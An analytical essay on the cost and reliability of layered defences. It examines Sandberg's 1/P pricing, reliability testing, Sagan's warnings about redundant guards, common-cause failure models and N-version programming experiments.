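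Lohn prices a defence at A/(p − p_best), where p is its probability of failure, A sets the scale and p_best is the failure rate of the best defence anyone can make. If A is 1 and p_best is zero, this is Sandberg's price, 1/p. If p_best is above zero, no amount of money can reduce the failure rate below it. Suppose no barrier can stop more than 90% of threats, so that p_best is 0.1. Ten layers then can't meet Sandberg's target of one in 10 billion at any finite price, because each would have to fail only 10% of the time, and the price rises without limit as p approaches that rate. Eleven layers cost about 470. The cheapest design has 29 or 30 layers that each fail about 45% of the time, and it costs 82. A limit on quality therefore favours more and weaker layers, which is the opposite of the effect of a fixed charge per layer.

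Lohn concludes from an example with an illustrative price curve that the best posture is "a modest number of medium hardness defenses", but warns that defenders may not be able to calculate precise curves for real defences. With Sandberg's price, the optimum also has medium hardness, with each layer stopping 63% of threats, but it takes 23 layers, which is more than a modest number. A fixed charge would bring the two answers closer together. Lohn also suggests first buying any defence that is obviously cheap and effective, then applying the analysis only to the safety still missing.

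A defence that faces many independent attacks needs a lower P for each attack. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives an example in which ten defences face five attacks and the permitted risk that any attack succeeds is one in a thousand. Each defence can then fail 43% of the time. At Sandberg's prices this design costs 23.4, about 1% more than the cheapest possible. Against a million attacks, 25 such defences keep the risk at or below one in a thousand.

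Lohn's 2019 analysis also covers defences that only delay an intruder until someone notices. If the defender's rate of detection is λ and each of n barriers delays the intruder by a time τ, the intruder gets through unseen with probability e^(-λτn). Only the product λτn matters, so one barrier that holds for ten minutes is as good as ten that hold for one minute each. If delay has a constant price per minute, this is the proportional case, and neither design has an advantage.

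Levitin and Hausken (2008), in *Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems*, study a defender who divides a budget between building spare elements and protecting each element. The attacker can spread its effort over all the elements or concentrate it on some. An element's vulnerability depends on what both sides spend on it, so a given strength has no fixed price, and the defender can't draw the curve g without knowing what the attacker will do.

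## What reliability and extra layers cost in practice

Sandberg expected the cost of a defence to rise as 1/P. Whether it does depends on whether he meant the cost of building a defence that fails, say, once in a million attacks, or the cost of showing that it fails so rarely. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) distinguishes achieving reliability from demonstrating it, because a builder may achieve a level of reliability that nobody can confirm.

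### Showing that a defence is reliable

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and the defence holds in all of them. If it really fails with probability P, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − P)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is no higher than P, the tester needs that chance to be at most 5%:

(1 − P)^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − P).

Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − P) is close to −P when P is small, n is about 3/P. Supporting a claim of one failure in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and one in a million takes 3 million. For testing, Sandberg's cost function is right apart from a factor of three. To be likely to pass, the defence also has to be more reliable than claimed, because one with a failure rate of exactly one in a thousand has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without failing.

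Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test computers that control aircraft. If the permitted probability of failure is 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight, the average time to a failure is about 10^10 hours. A tester with one copy of the system would wait 1.1 million years, on average, to see it fail. Ten copies would reduce the wait to 114,000 years and 10,000 copies to 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten. To give 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement, the test would have to run three times as long without a failure.

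The target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that even at 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

The time needed to test a system's reliability depends on how quickly each trial can run. Butler and Finelli calculate that 1.3 years of testing could show that a system making one decision a day meets the same target, if each test takes a tenth of a second. Defences against epidemics or nuclear attack can't be tested this way, because realistic trials are slow, expensive or impossible.

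Past success is weak evidence of very high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer with no prior opinion, who has watched a system run for t hours without failure, should give it only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failure. A developer's good record adds little. If a method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems in n attempts, the same kind of observer should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes and far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion.

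Sandberg's ten layers seem to avoid the problem. Showing with 95% confidence that a layer fails at most 10% of the time takes 29 trials without a failure, so ten layers take 290, while an equally reliable single defence takes 30 billion. Ten claims at 95% confidence each give only about 60% confidence that all ten are true, but increasing the number of failure-free trials to 51 per layer, or 510 in total, raises that to 95%.

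The whole reduction in testing comes from assuming that the layers are independent. The tenth layer has to stop the one threat in a billion that beats the other nine. A tester who wants 29 of those threats must start with 29 billion, almost exactly as many as the single defence required. For the same reason, Butler and Finelli conclude that no feasible experiment can establish independence at this level.

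### Building a reliable defence

Littlewood and Strigini give test figures for a military-style command and control program whose developers fixed a fault each time it failed. After 40 failures, the program had run for 6,380 units of time and its estimated mean time to failure was 289 units. After 130 failures, it had run for 74,364 units and the estimate had risen to 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the program only 3.6 times as reliable. Over that range, testing time rises roughly as 1/P^1.9, much faster than Sandberg assumed cost would rise.

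Faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. The command and control program is a single case at modest reliability, but Littlewood and Strigini report consistently seeing the same diminishing returns.

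Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment on six programs. In the program they describe in detail, each fix cut the failure rate by a factor of about four, so the expected wait for the next fault grew about fourfold each time. The last wait therefore makes up most of the total, which is inversely proportional to the final failure rate. If the trend continued to a failure rate of 10^-9 per flight, finding the last fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

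Engineers who study how to allocate reliability among components often assume a curve of this kind. In a common test problem, a component's cost is proportional to (−T/ln r)^1.5, where r is the probability that it survives a working period T. When failure is rare, −ln r is almost equal to the probability of failure, so the cost is roughly proportional to that probability to the power −1.5. If Sandberg's defences each cost 1/P^1.5, the ten layers would cost 316 in total and the single defence would cost 10^15. But the exponent is an assumption of the test problem, so it isn't evidence of what real components cost.

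Walls and bridges can be made much more reliable for relatively little extra money. Suppose the heaviest load on a bridge each year follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10 tonnes and a standard deviation of 1 tonne. A bridge that carries 13 tonnes fails in about one year in 740, and one that carries 16 tonnes fails in about one year in a billion. If the price is proportional to the load the bridge can carry, the stronger bridge costs 23% more and is over a million times less likely to fail in a given year.

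This works because extreme loads are rare. If the probability of a load above c tonnes fell only as 1/c, a builder would have to double the strength to halve the risk, and the price would be proportional to 1/P. Sandberg's rule therefore suits threats that can be vastly larger than usual, but it greatly overestimates the price of protection against threats that are all about the same size. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no measurable stress, like the load on a bridge, that it could be strengthened against. It fails on particular combinations of events that nobody thought of.

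Industry grades reliability in factors of ten. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. A level 1 function that acts on demand may fail on between one in 100 and one in 10 demands, and a level 4 function on fewer than one in 10,000. Operators of telephone and computer services count "nines" of availability. Three nines, or 99.9%, allow almost nine hours of downtime a year, and five nines allow about five minutes. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

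These grades don't set prices, but a builder can often reach a higher one by duplicating equipment. If two sites are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down at once 0.01% of the time. The second site doubles the cost and raises availability from 99% to 99.99%, while the 1/P rule would predict a hundredfold increase in cost. A very reliable service sold as a single product may therefore consist of several layers and be priced accordingly.

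The equipment that joins the copies can cancel the gain. Brooker (2019), an engineer writing about replicated computer systems, gives a first rule that the complexity added by redundancy must not reduce availability more than the redundancy increases it. If the switch between the two sites causes an outage 1% of the time, the pair is down about 1.01% of the time, slightly more than one site alone. Brooker also says the system must be able to run in a degraded state, tell healthy copies from failed ones and return to full redundancy afterwards. All three need machinery that Sandberg's N/Q leaves out.

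The cost of mathematically proving a program correct depends on the program's size and complexity, not on P. In 2009 an Australian team completed a machine-checked proof that the code of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, matches its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, while designing and writing the kernel took about two. A large initial cost, with little added cost for further strength, favours a single defence. Littlewood and Strigini had warned that a proof can contain errors and that it applies to a formal description of the product, not to the product in the real world. Better proof tools reduce the risk of errors in the proof, but they can't prevent a proved program from running on a faulty chip or following a specification that omits something.

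### A cryptographic key

The clearest exception to the 1/P rule is a cryptographic key, the secret number used to decrypt a message. A random key of k bits is one of 2^k equally likely numbers, so a single guess succeeds with probability 2^-k. Each added bit halves that probability at almost no cost to the defender.

A 128-bit key takes up 16 bytes of memory, and a 64-bit key takes up eight. An attacker who tries a trillion keys a second would find the 64-bit key within seven months, but would have only about one chance in 10^17 of finding the 128-bit key in a century. If price rose in inverse proportion to the chance that a single guess succeeds, the longer key would cost 18 billion billion times as much as the shorter one. In practice, it needs only eight more bytes and a little more computing time. Ten separate locks with keys of about 13 bits each would give the same protection against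 a single guess, but the defender would have to build and maintain all ten.

So Sandberg's expectation isn't a general law. Encryption makes one part of the defence almost perfect for almost nothing, but 2^-k is only the probability of guessing the key, and attackers have other methods. The FBI agents in Mann's story recorded a passphrase as its owner typed it, and a longer key would not have stopped them. If thieves copy one key in a thousand, the defence fails at least one time in a thousand, however long the keys are. Further protection then has to come from guarding the key with locks, staff and software, whose costs are more like those above.

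### False alarms and upkeep

False alarms, like those at the ten checkpoints, add up from layer to layer. If each of N layers wrongly blocks a fraction f of legitimate cases, independently of the others, the fraction that the whole defence blocks is

1 − (1 − f)^N.

If ten layers each wrongly block 5% of legitimate cases, and their errors are independent, together they block 40% of those cases. The 23 layers that minimise cost at Sandberg's prices would block 69%. To keep the total at 5% with ten layers, each could wrongly block only about 0.5%.

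These false alarms need not be independent either, and the defender does better when they overlap. If each of ten layers blocks 5% of innocent people, together they block 5% when the same unusual people set off every alarm, and 50% when no innocent person sets off more than one. Weaker layers may also raise fewer false alarms, since a layer that only has to stop 63% of attackers can let more doubtful cases through.

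One remedy is to block a case only when at least two of the ten layers flag it. At f = 5%, false alarms fall from 40% to 8.6%. The probability that a threat gets through rises from one in 10 billion to about 91 in 10 billion, because a threat now passes even if one layer catches it. For most purposes that is a good trade. However, the detectors must report to a shared decision-maker, which has no backup. The rule also can't be applied to walls or locked doors, because each acts alone.

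False alarms block legitimate cases, and they can also lead staff to bypass the layer. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, argues that the most dedicated workers will defeat safeguards that get in the way of their work. They prop open locked doors with waste baskets and write down passwords that are too hard to remember. A layer bypassed in this way still costs the same but may stop nobody. If the designer measured Q before staff found the workaround, the figure will be wrong.

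Diversity also makes layers more expensive to run. Daniel Geer, a computer security specialist, makes this point about computers in ACM Queue's *The Evolution of Security*. An organisation can manage thousands of identical machines with the same automated tools, but one attack may work on all of them. A mixture of machines is safer from that attack but harder to manage. Sandberg's price of N/Q may therefore fit ten copies of one layer better than ten different layers, although his probability of Q^N requires different layers.

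### Sagan's warning about redundancy

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan replied that this could make the sites less secure. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) gives three reasons: an extra component can disable all the others, people do less when they expect others to act, and people take more risks when they feel protected.

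Sagan's example of the first is an aircraft engine, in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints. An extra engine can keep the aircraft flying when the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures are of the destructive kind. If each engine fails with probability q and any one can keep the aircraft in the air, N engines lose it with probability

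1 − (1 − 0.4q)^N + (0.6q)^N.

Suppose an engine fails on one flight in a thousand, and 40% of engine failures destroy the aircraft even if its other engines still work. In 10,000 flights, there would be about 10 losses with one engine, 8 with two, 12 with three and 16 with four. Two engines are safest, and three are riskier than one. According to Sagan, Boeing used an analysis of this kind when it gave the 777 two engines rather than three or more.

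The 40% figure makes the effect easy to see, but when a system is already reliable, a far smaller figure is enough to make an extra layer harmful. Sandberg's tenth layer lowers the probability of failure from one in a billion to one in 10 billion, a gain of 9 in 10 billion. If that layer has even a one-in-a-billion chance of disabling all the others, the defender is better off with nine. At the Fermi nuclear reactor, a safety device broke off and blocked the flow of coolant.

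Guards can also be insider threats. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, cite a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Indian officials posted extra guards at Indira Gandhi's residence after death threats in 1984, and one of the two guards who killed her that October was among those added.

Sagan calls the second effect "social shirking". Unlike spare pumps, guards know about each other and may leave the work to one another. Norman suspects that this helps explain the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which had switches installed upside down although more than 100 people had reviewed it.

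Sagan's worked example starts with one guard who is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, recalculated the example in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply in the same issue of *Risk Analysis*. He multiplies each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for every guard added, instead of subtracting a fixed amount. If each of n guards has effectiveness e, the force stops an attack with probability 1 − (1 − e)^n.

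| Guards | No shirking | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 99.98% | 0% | 91% | 99% |

On Sagan's assumption, a second guard helps, a third does slight harm and a sixth makes the whole force useless. With a multiplier of 0.85, the force is at its best with five guards and declines slowly after that. With 0.95, it keeps improving well beyond six. Bunn finds multiplication more plausible than Sagan's assumption, because many sites employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently don't believe that each guard becomes worthless. No public data show which assumption is right. Even mild shirking matters for Sandberg's calculation. Six guards let through about one attack in 4,000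 with no shirking, but about one in 180 with a multiplier of 0.95.

Bunn also describes ways in which extra guards can make a site safer. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight. A larger force also makes it possible to require that nobody performs a critical task alone. One traitor is a serious danger among five guards facing three attackers, but probably not among twenty. However, Bunn adds drawbacks that Sagan had not mentioned. A site that expands its force in a hurry may overwork its guards, check their backgrounds less carefully and train them for less time. Interviews suggested that all of this was happening at some American plants after 2001. Bunn proposed using the mock attacks that these sites already stage to measure how performance changes with the size of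 the force.

Sagan's third effect is overcompensation. Laws requiring childproof caps on aspirin bottles, he reports, led to more poisonings because parents left the bottles out of the medicine cabinet. He explains the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 the same way. Engineers feared that cold would stop a rubber ring, the primary O-ring, from sealing a joint in the booster rocket. Four senior managers at Thiokol, which made the booster, dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them of the secondary O-ring. The cold disabled both. The sociologist Diane Vaughan blames NASA's rules for judging acceptable risk, which led careful people to approve a dangerous launch. Sagan replies that this doesn't explain why nobody pressed harder for a delay. Belief in a backup seems to explain that better.

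Other replies questioned how widely Sagan's argument applies. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, reports George Apostolakis's objection that extra guards may not count as redundancy, because one guard can't necessarily do the whole job. By the two-part rule for counting layers, he is right about a guard who would lose to three attackers. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, holds that Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy, and distinguishes failures that one component induces in another from failures with a common external cause. The engine fire is an induced failure, and each added engine makes it more likely because any engine can start it. The cold that disabled both O-rings was an external cause, which a third O-ring would not have made more likely.

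In a 2008 paper in *Risk Analysis*, Ghaffarzadegan tested the three effects with a computer simulation of a site that hires guards whenever security seems too low. Infiltrators among the new guards made security fall, and each fall led to more hiring. Shirking alone only wasted money. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security, but it led managers to run more risky facilities until the site neared the limit of what its guards could protect. Security recovered when managers got better at supervising guards as they hired more.

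The finding about shirking depends on a formula that Ghaffarzadegan chose. In the simulation, a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55%, so a large enough force always makes up the loss. But under this formula, a manager who pays for two more guards on a force of ten reduces its strength from 10 to 8.4, and the force has to reach about eighteen guards before it is stronger than the original ten.

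Bunn and Sagan still advise using several layers, provided that the system "genuinely offers defense in depth". They warn managers against relying on any one measure, and their examples show how badly trusted measures can perform. A maker of radiation detectors gave a security expert a test sample it was confident its detector would catch, and he carried it through undetected three times out of five. In a study of 120 types of tamper-evident seal, the testers defeated every one, in about five minutes on average, with materials from a hardware store.

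## How shared causes of failure change the result

Sandberg's ten layers let through one threat in 10 billion only if they fail independently. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables all ten layers, the defence lets through about one threat in 100. A single defence with that same failure rate costs no more than the ten layers.

### A cause that every layer shares

Engineers usually estimate the effect of shared causes with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call it perhaps the most widely used approach across industries. The model divides each layer's failures into two parts. A share β comes from common causes, which disable every layer at once, and the other failures happen independently. If a layer fails with probability Q, then common causes defeat the whole defence with probability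 βQ, and each layer fails by itself with probability (1 − β)Q. The defence as a whole fails if a common cause occurs or if all N layers fail by themselves:

P ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)^N.

For Sandberg's layers, Q is 0.1. If β is also 0.1, the first term is 0.01 however many layers there are. With ten layers, the second term is about 3.5 × 10^-11, which is negligible.

| Layers | P if failures are independent | P if β is 10% |
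|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.007% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.000% |

The second layer does most of the work, and the last seven together lower P by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

A common-cause term like this one appears in Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of protection at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Sakharov gives the probability that two barriers both fail as

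q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂,

where q_cc is the probability that a common cause defeats both, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each fails when no common cause is at work. As with the three pumps on one power supply, even a small q_cc can dominate the result. At the collider, some monitors watch the magnets' power and others watch for stray particles, so they work on different principles. They may still depend on the same equipment to dump the beam. Sakharov therefore warns that diversity can support independence but doesn't guarantee it.

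Estimates of β come mostly from checklists. The 37-question checklist in IEC 61508 gives values from 0.5% to 5% for the units that make decisions, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and parts such as valves. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, ranges from 30% for the worst designs to 0.1% for the best. Even at 0.1%, Sandberg's ten layers would fail one time in 10,000, a million times as often as he calculated. These numbers rest on judgement, and critics of the IEC checklist find its scores somewhat arbitrary. They are also meant for industrial equipment, and layers as different as deterrence and border checks could share more of their failures or fewer.

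The model is too pessimistic in assuming that a common cause always disables every layer. IGEM, the British institution for gas engineers, notes that the basic version applies to a pair of redundant items. With ten layers, some might survive. But even if every common cause left one layer working, that layer would still fail 10% of the time. About one threat in 1,000 would then get through, so Sandberg's figure would still be too optimistic.

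The model is too optimistic in that it omits failures that one part causes in another, like Sagan's engine fire. Zio (2025) gives the example of the 2003 blackout in north-eastern America, a cascade in which the loss of one part put more load on the others.

### What remains of the saving

With β at 10%, Sandberg's ten layers fail 1% of the time and cost 100, the same as a single defence with that failure rate at his prices. Three layers fail almost as rarely and cost 30, so a defender who stops at three still saves about two thirds of the money.

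To meet the original target of one failure in 10 billion, the defender has to bring βQ down to 10^-10, so each layer can fail only about once in a billion. One such layer costs 10^9. Two of them would both fail independently only about once in 10^18, so a third would add almost nothing. The two layers cost 2 × 10^9, while a single defence that meets the target costs 10^10. Layering is therefore five times cheaper, compared with a hundred million times cheaper in Sandberg's calculation, and each layer has to be nearly as good as the "super defense" he wanted to avoid.

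For any strict target P, two layers cost about 2β/P and a single defence costs 1/P, so two layers are cheaper by a factor of 1/(2β). That factor is 50 if β is 1%, but only 1 if β is 50%, which means no saving.

This calculation keeps β at 10% while the layers improve. The new layers fail 100 million times less often than Sandberg's, so they must also have 100 million times fewer shared failures. This could be true if the money buys sturdier parts, since Rausand and Lundteigen list better components among the measures that reduce common causes as well as independent failures. It is much less plausible when the common cause lies outside the layers, in a power supply or a mistaken specification. The formula is then

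P ≈ c + Q^N,

where c is the probability of the shared failure and doesn't depend on what the defender spends on layers. If c is one in 100,000, P can't fall below that, however many layers there are and however good they are.

Adding layers could overcome the floor in Lohn's price curve, which limits each barrier separately, but not a limit on the whole defence.

The single defence benefits from this only if it isn't exposed to the common cause. If one large barrier relies on the same power supply, it has the same minimum chance of failure, and neither design reaches the target until someone improves the supply. If a safer supply costs 1/c, as Sandberg's cost function implies, lowering c to 10^-10 costs 10 billion, which cancels the saving from layers. The defender could instead build ten independent supplies for 10 each. This applies Sandberg's argument to the supplies, and it works only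 if they don't share a cause of failure themselves.

Shared failures also change which layered design is best. The 23 layers that minimised cost under independence each fail 37% of the time, so with β at 10% the whole defence fails 3.7% of the time, compared with 1% for Sandberg's ten stronger layers. Lohn reaches a similar conclusion with a different formula, in which each layer after the first is f times as likely to fail once the earlier ones have failed. This multiplies P by f^(N−1). Both designs fail once in 10 billion when f is 1, but when f is 2, Sandberg's ten layers fail about once in 20 million and the 23 weaker ones about once in 2,400.

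### Threats that differ in difficulty

Layers can fail together even if they share no equipment, staff or location, because some threats are harder to stop than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) analysed this effect in software in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. They proved that programs written by separate teams to the same specification fail independently, on average, only if every input is equally difficult.

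Two coins can illustrate the effect of a shared cause. Under one condition each coin shows tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%, with both coins always under the same condition. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin shows tails half the time. Both show tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give. Neither coin affects the other, but when the first shows tails, the 60% condition is more likely to be in force, so the second is more likely to show tails too.

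For layers, let θ be the difficulty of a threat, meaning the probability that a layer of a given kind fails against it. Q is the average of θ over all the threats that might come. Two layers of the same kind both fail against a particular threat with probability θ². Averaging over threats gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = Q² + Var(θ).

The variance, Var(θ), is the average squared distance of θ from Q. It is zero if all threats are equally difficult. If difficulty varies, the variance is positive and multiplying Q by Q gives too low an answer.

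Suppose 90% of threats have a 1% chance of beating each layer and the other 10% have a 91% chance. The average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.1, which is Sandberg's Q. The variance is 0.0729, so two layers both fail 8.3% of the time, rather than the 1% expected if they failed independently. A threat that has beaten the first layer has a 91% chance of being one of the harder 10%. The second layer therefore stops only 17% of the threats that reach it, compared with 90% of all threats.

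For N layers, P is the average of θ^N. With ten layers it is

0.9 × 0.01^10 + 0.1 × 0.91^10 ≈ 0.039.

The defence fails about once in 26 threats, nearly 400 million times as often as Sandberg calculated. An opponent who could pick the hard threats would get through 39% of the time.

Ten layers still cost 100, while a single defence that fails 3.9% of the time costs only 26, so layers are now the more expensive option for modest targets. They are cheaper again at strict targets, from 39 layers upwards, because every further layer stops 9% of the hard threats that reach it. With 220 layers, P falls to one in 10 billion at a cost of 2,200, while an equally reliable single defence would cost 4.5 million times as much. But using 220 layers is hardly practical. If each layer wrongly blocked just 1% of legitimate cases, independently of the others, together they would block 89% of legitimate cases.

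The beta-factor model is an extreme case of the same formula. If common causes always defeat every layer, θ is 1 in those cases, and adding layers does not reduce their contribution to P. The benefit of adding layers therefore depends heavily on whether the hardest threats beat a layer 91% of the time or always. A defender could easily fail to tell these apart, because the difference would become clear only after a layer had faced dozens of hard threats.

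Failures can be correlated even when the average failure rate is very low. In an example from *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), failures occur only among 1% of inputs, and the average program fails 0.58% of the time. Two programs both fail 0.37% of the time, 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, so the second fails in 64% of the cases where the first does.

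Eckhardt and Lee calculated how shared causes of failure could increase the number of programs needed in a system that takes a majority vote. With failure rates they thought reasonable to expect, the system needs 17 programs to bring its probability of failure below one in a billion. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty really varies between inputs, but later experiments have repeatedly found more joint failures than independence predicts. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), for instance, programs written by AI agents failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected under independence.

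### Layers built to fail on different threats

All this assumes layers of one kind, for which the same threats are hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. Let θ_A be the difficulty of a threat for layers of kind A, and θ_B its difficulty for kind B. One layer of each kind both fail with probability

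Q_A × Q_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the threats that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It is negative if those threats tend to be easy for B, and the pair then does better than it would if A and B failed independently.

Suppose the hard threats fall into two groups. One tenth of all threats beat A-layers 91% of the time, and a different tenth beat B-layers 91% of the time. In every other case, a threat beats a layer 1% of the time. Each layer still fails 10% of the time on average. Two A-layers both fail 8.3% of the time, but an A-layer and a B-layer both fail 0.19% of the time, about a fifth of what independence predicts. The difference grows with the number of layers.

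| Design | P |
|---|---|
| Ten A-layers | 3.9% |
| Eleven A-layers | 3.5% |
| Nine A-layers and one B-layer | 0.043% |
| Five A-layers and five B-layers | 1.2 in 100 billion |

Replacing one A-layer with a B-layer makes the defence about 90 times safer, while adding an eleventh A-layer hardly changes it. An even split between A-layers and B-layers is eight times less likely to fail than Sandberg's one in 10 billion. Littlewood and Miller proved a general version of this advantage of even splits for systems that survive as long as one program works. For example, if five programs are written using three methods, a 2-2-1 split is better than a 3-1-1 split, other things being equal.

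The even split looks good because no threat in the example is hard for both kinds of layer. If one threat in 1,000 beat each layer of either kind 91% of the time, all ten layers would fail against 39% of those threats, and P would be at least 0.039%. A defender would need to know that such threats are rarer than about one in 4 billion before relying on Sandberg's figure. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. They still expect two different methods to do better than one method used twice, if the programs are equally reliable.

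Diversity can make things worse if the different layer is much weaker. Suppose the only alternative to a second A-layer is a layer that fails against 90% of threats, whether easy or hard. Its failures are independent of the A-layer's, but the two together fail 9% of the time, compared with 8.3% for two A-layers. Littlewood and colleagues also point out that the best pair may contain neither of the two best methods, because two slightly worse ones can differ more in what they find hard.

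In one arrangement, probabilities can be multiplied without knowing the covariance. Littlewood and Rushby (2010), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, take it from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so it can't plausibly be called free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and simple enough that its design might be perfect, meaning it would never fail because of a design fault.

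Let p_A be the probability that the primary system fails when a threat comes, and p_B the probability that the secondary system's design is imperfect. The reactor is in danger only if the primary system fails and the secondary design is imperfect. Whether the design is perfect doesn't depend on which threat comes, so the primary system's failure doesn't change p_B. The probability that both systems fail is therefore at most p_A × p_B, even if an imperfect secondary system fails every time the primary one does. If p_A is one in a thousand and p_B is 1%, that limit is one in 100,000.

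This bound averages over secondary systems that might be perfect or imperfect, but a real one is either perfect or not. There is a 1% chance that it is imperfect, in which case the pair could fail as often as once in a thousand, and the same flaw would be there for every later threat. The proof also assumes that p_A and p_B are known. Someone who is unsure of both may have reason to think that they are high or low together. Littlewood and Rushby also leave out hardware failures, arguing that engineers understand them better. For Sandberg's purposes, the result favours backing up a complicated layer with a simple one that people can check thoroughly.

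### An eleventh layer or a lower β

With ten layers and β at 10%, an eleventh layer costs another 10 and lowers P by about 3 in 100 billion. Reducing β by less than a ten-millionth of a percentage point would lower P by the same amount. Halving β would lower P from 1% to 0.5%. β would have to be about one in a billion for the ten layers to fail only twice as often as Sandberg calculated.

An extra layer lowers P more when the defender has few layers. With two layers, adding a third lowers P from 1.81% to 1.07%, while halving β lowers it to 1.40%. Once there are three layers, halving β helps more, lowering P from 1.07% to 0.59%, compared with 1.007% for adding a fourth layer.

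To find ways of lowering β, Rausand and Lundteigen separate the root cause of a common failure from the coupling factor, the shared feature that exposes all the layers to that cause. If damp ruins two sensors in the same room, the damp is the root cause and the room is the coupling factor. Drying the room removes the root cause, so it also prevents damp from ruining just one sensor. Moving one sensor to a different room removes the coupling, but the sensor left behind is as likely to fail as before. Shared software, procedures and maintenance staff are also coupling factors, and are harder to notice than a shared room.

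Sandberg's formula doesn't include the cost of separating the layers. Suppose a defender with a budget of 100 builds three layers for 30 and spends the other 70 on separating them. If that reduces β from 10% to 1%, the defence fails about once in 500 times, a fifth as often as ten layers with β at 10%. Whether spending 70 would reduce β that much depends on what the layers share. The IEC checklist is little help in deciding how to divide the budget, because carrying out one or a few of its measures may not change the calculated β.

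## What experiments and accidents show about independence

Since the late 1970s, software engineers have tried to build reliable systems in much the way Sandberg recommends. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, all the programs run on the same input, and the system adopts the majority answer. The method relies on the same assumption as Q^N, that failures are independent. Researchers have been able to test this assumption far more thoroughly for software than for walls or guards, because a computer can run a program a million times.

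The teams have to be separate because copies of one program share its faults. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, carried two guidance units with identical hardware and software. The active unit shut down when a number overflowed, and the backup had already shut down for the same reason, as Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp recount. Identical copies can still help when a fault shows up only in a rare internal state. Tandem's computers ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step, and Littlewood and colleagues cite records in which this arrangement survived 82% of software failures.

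### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. At the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine, 27 students each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read a set of radar echoes, checked 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults.

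The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared every output with that of a reference program. They estimated that this was equivalent to about twenty years of use. Six programs never failed. The average failure rate was 0.07%, and the worst program's was just under 1%.

*Reliability via N-version programming?* reports that at least two programs failed on the same input in 1,255 of one million tests. If the programs had failed independently, about 127 such tests would have been expected. The excess was 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Three or more programs failed together in 704 tests, where fewer than one would have been expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

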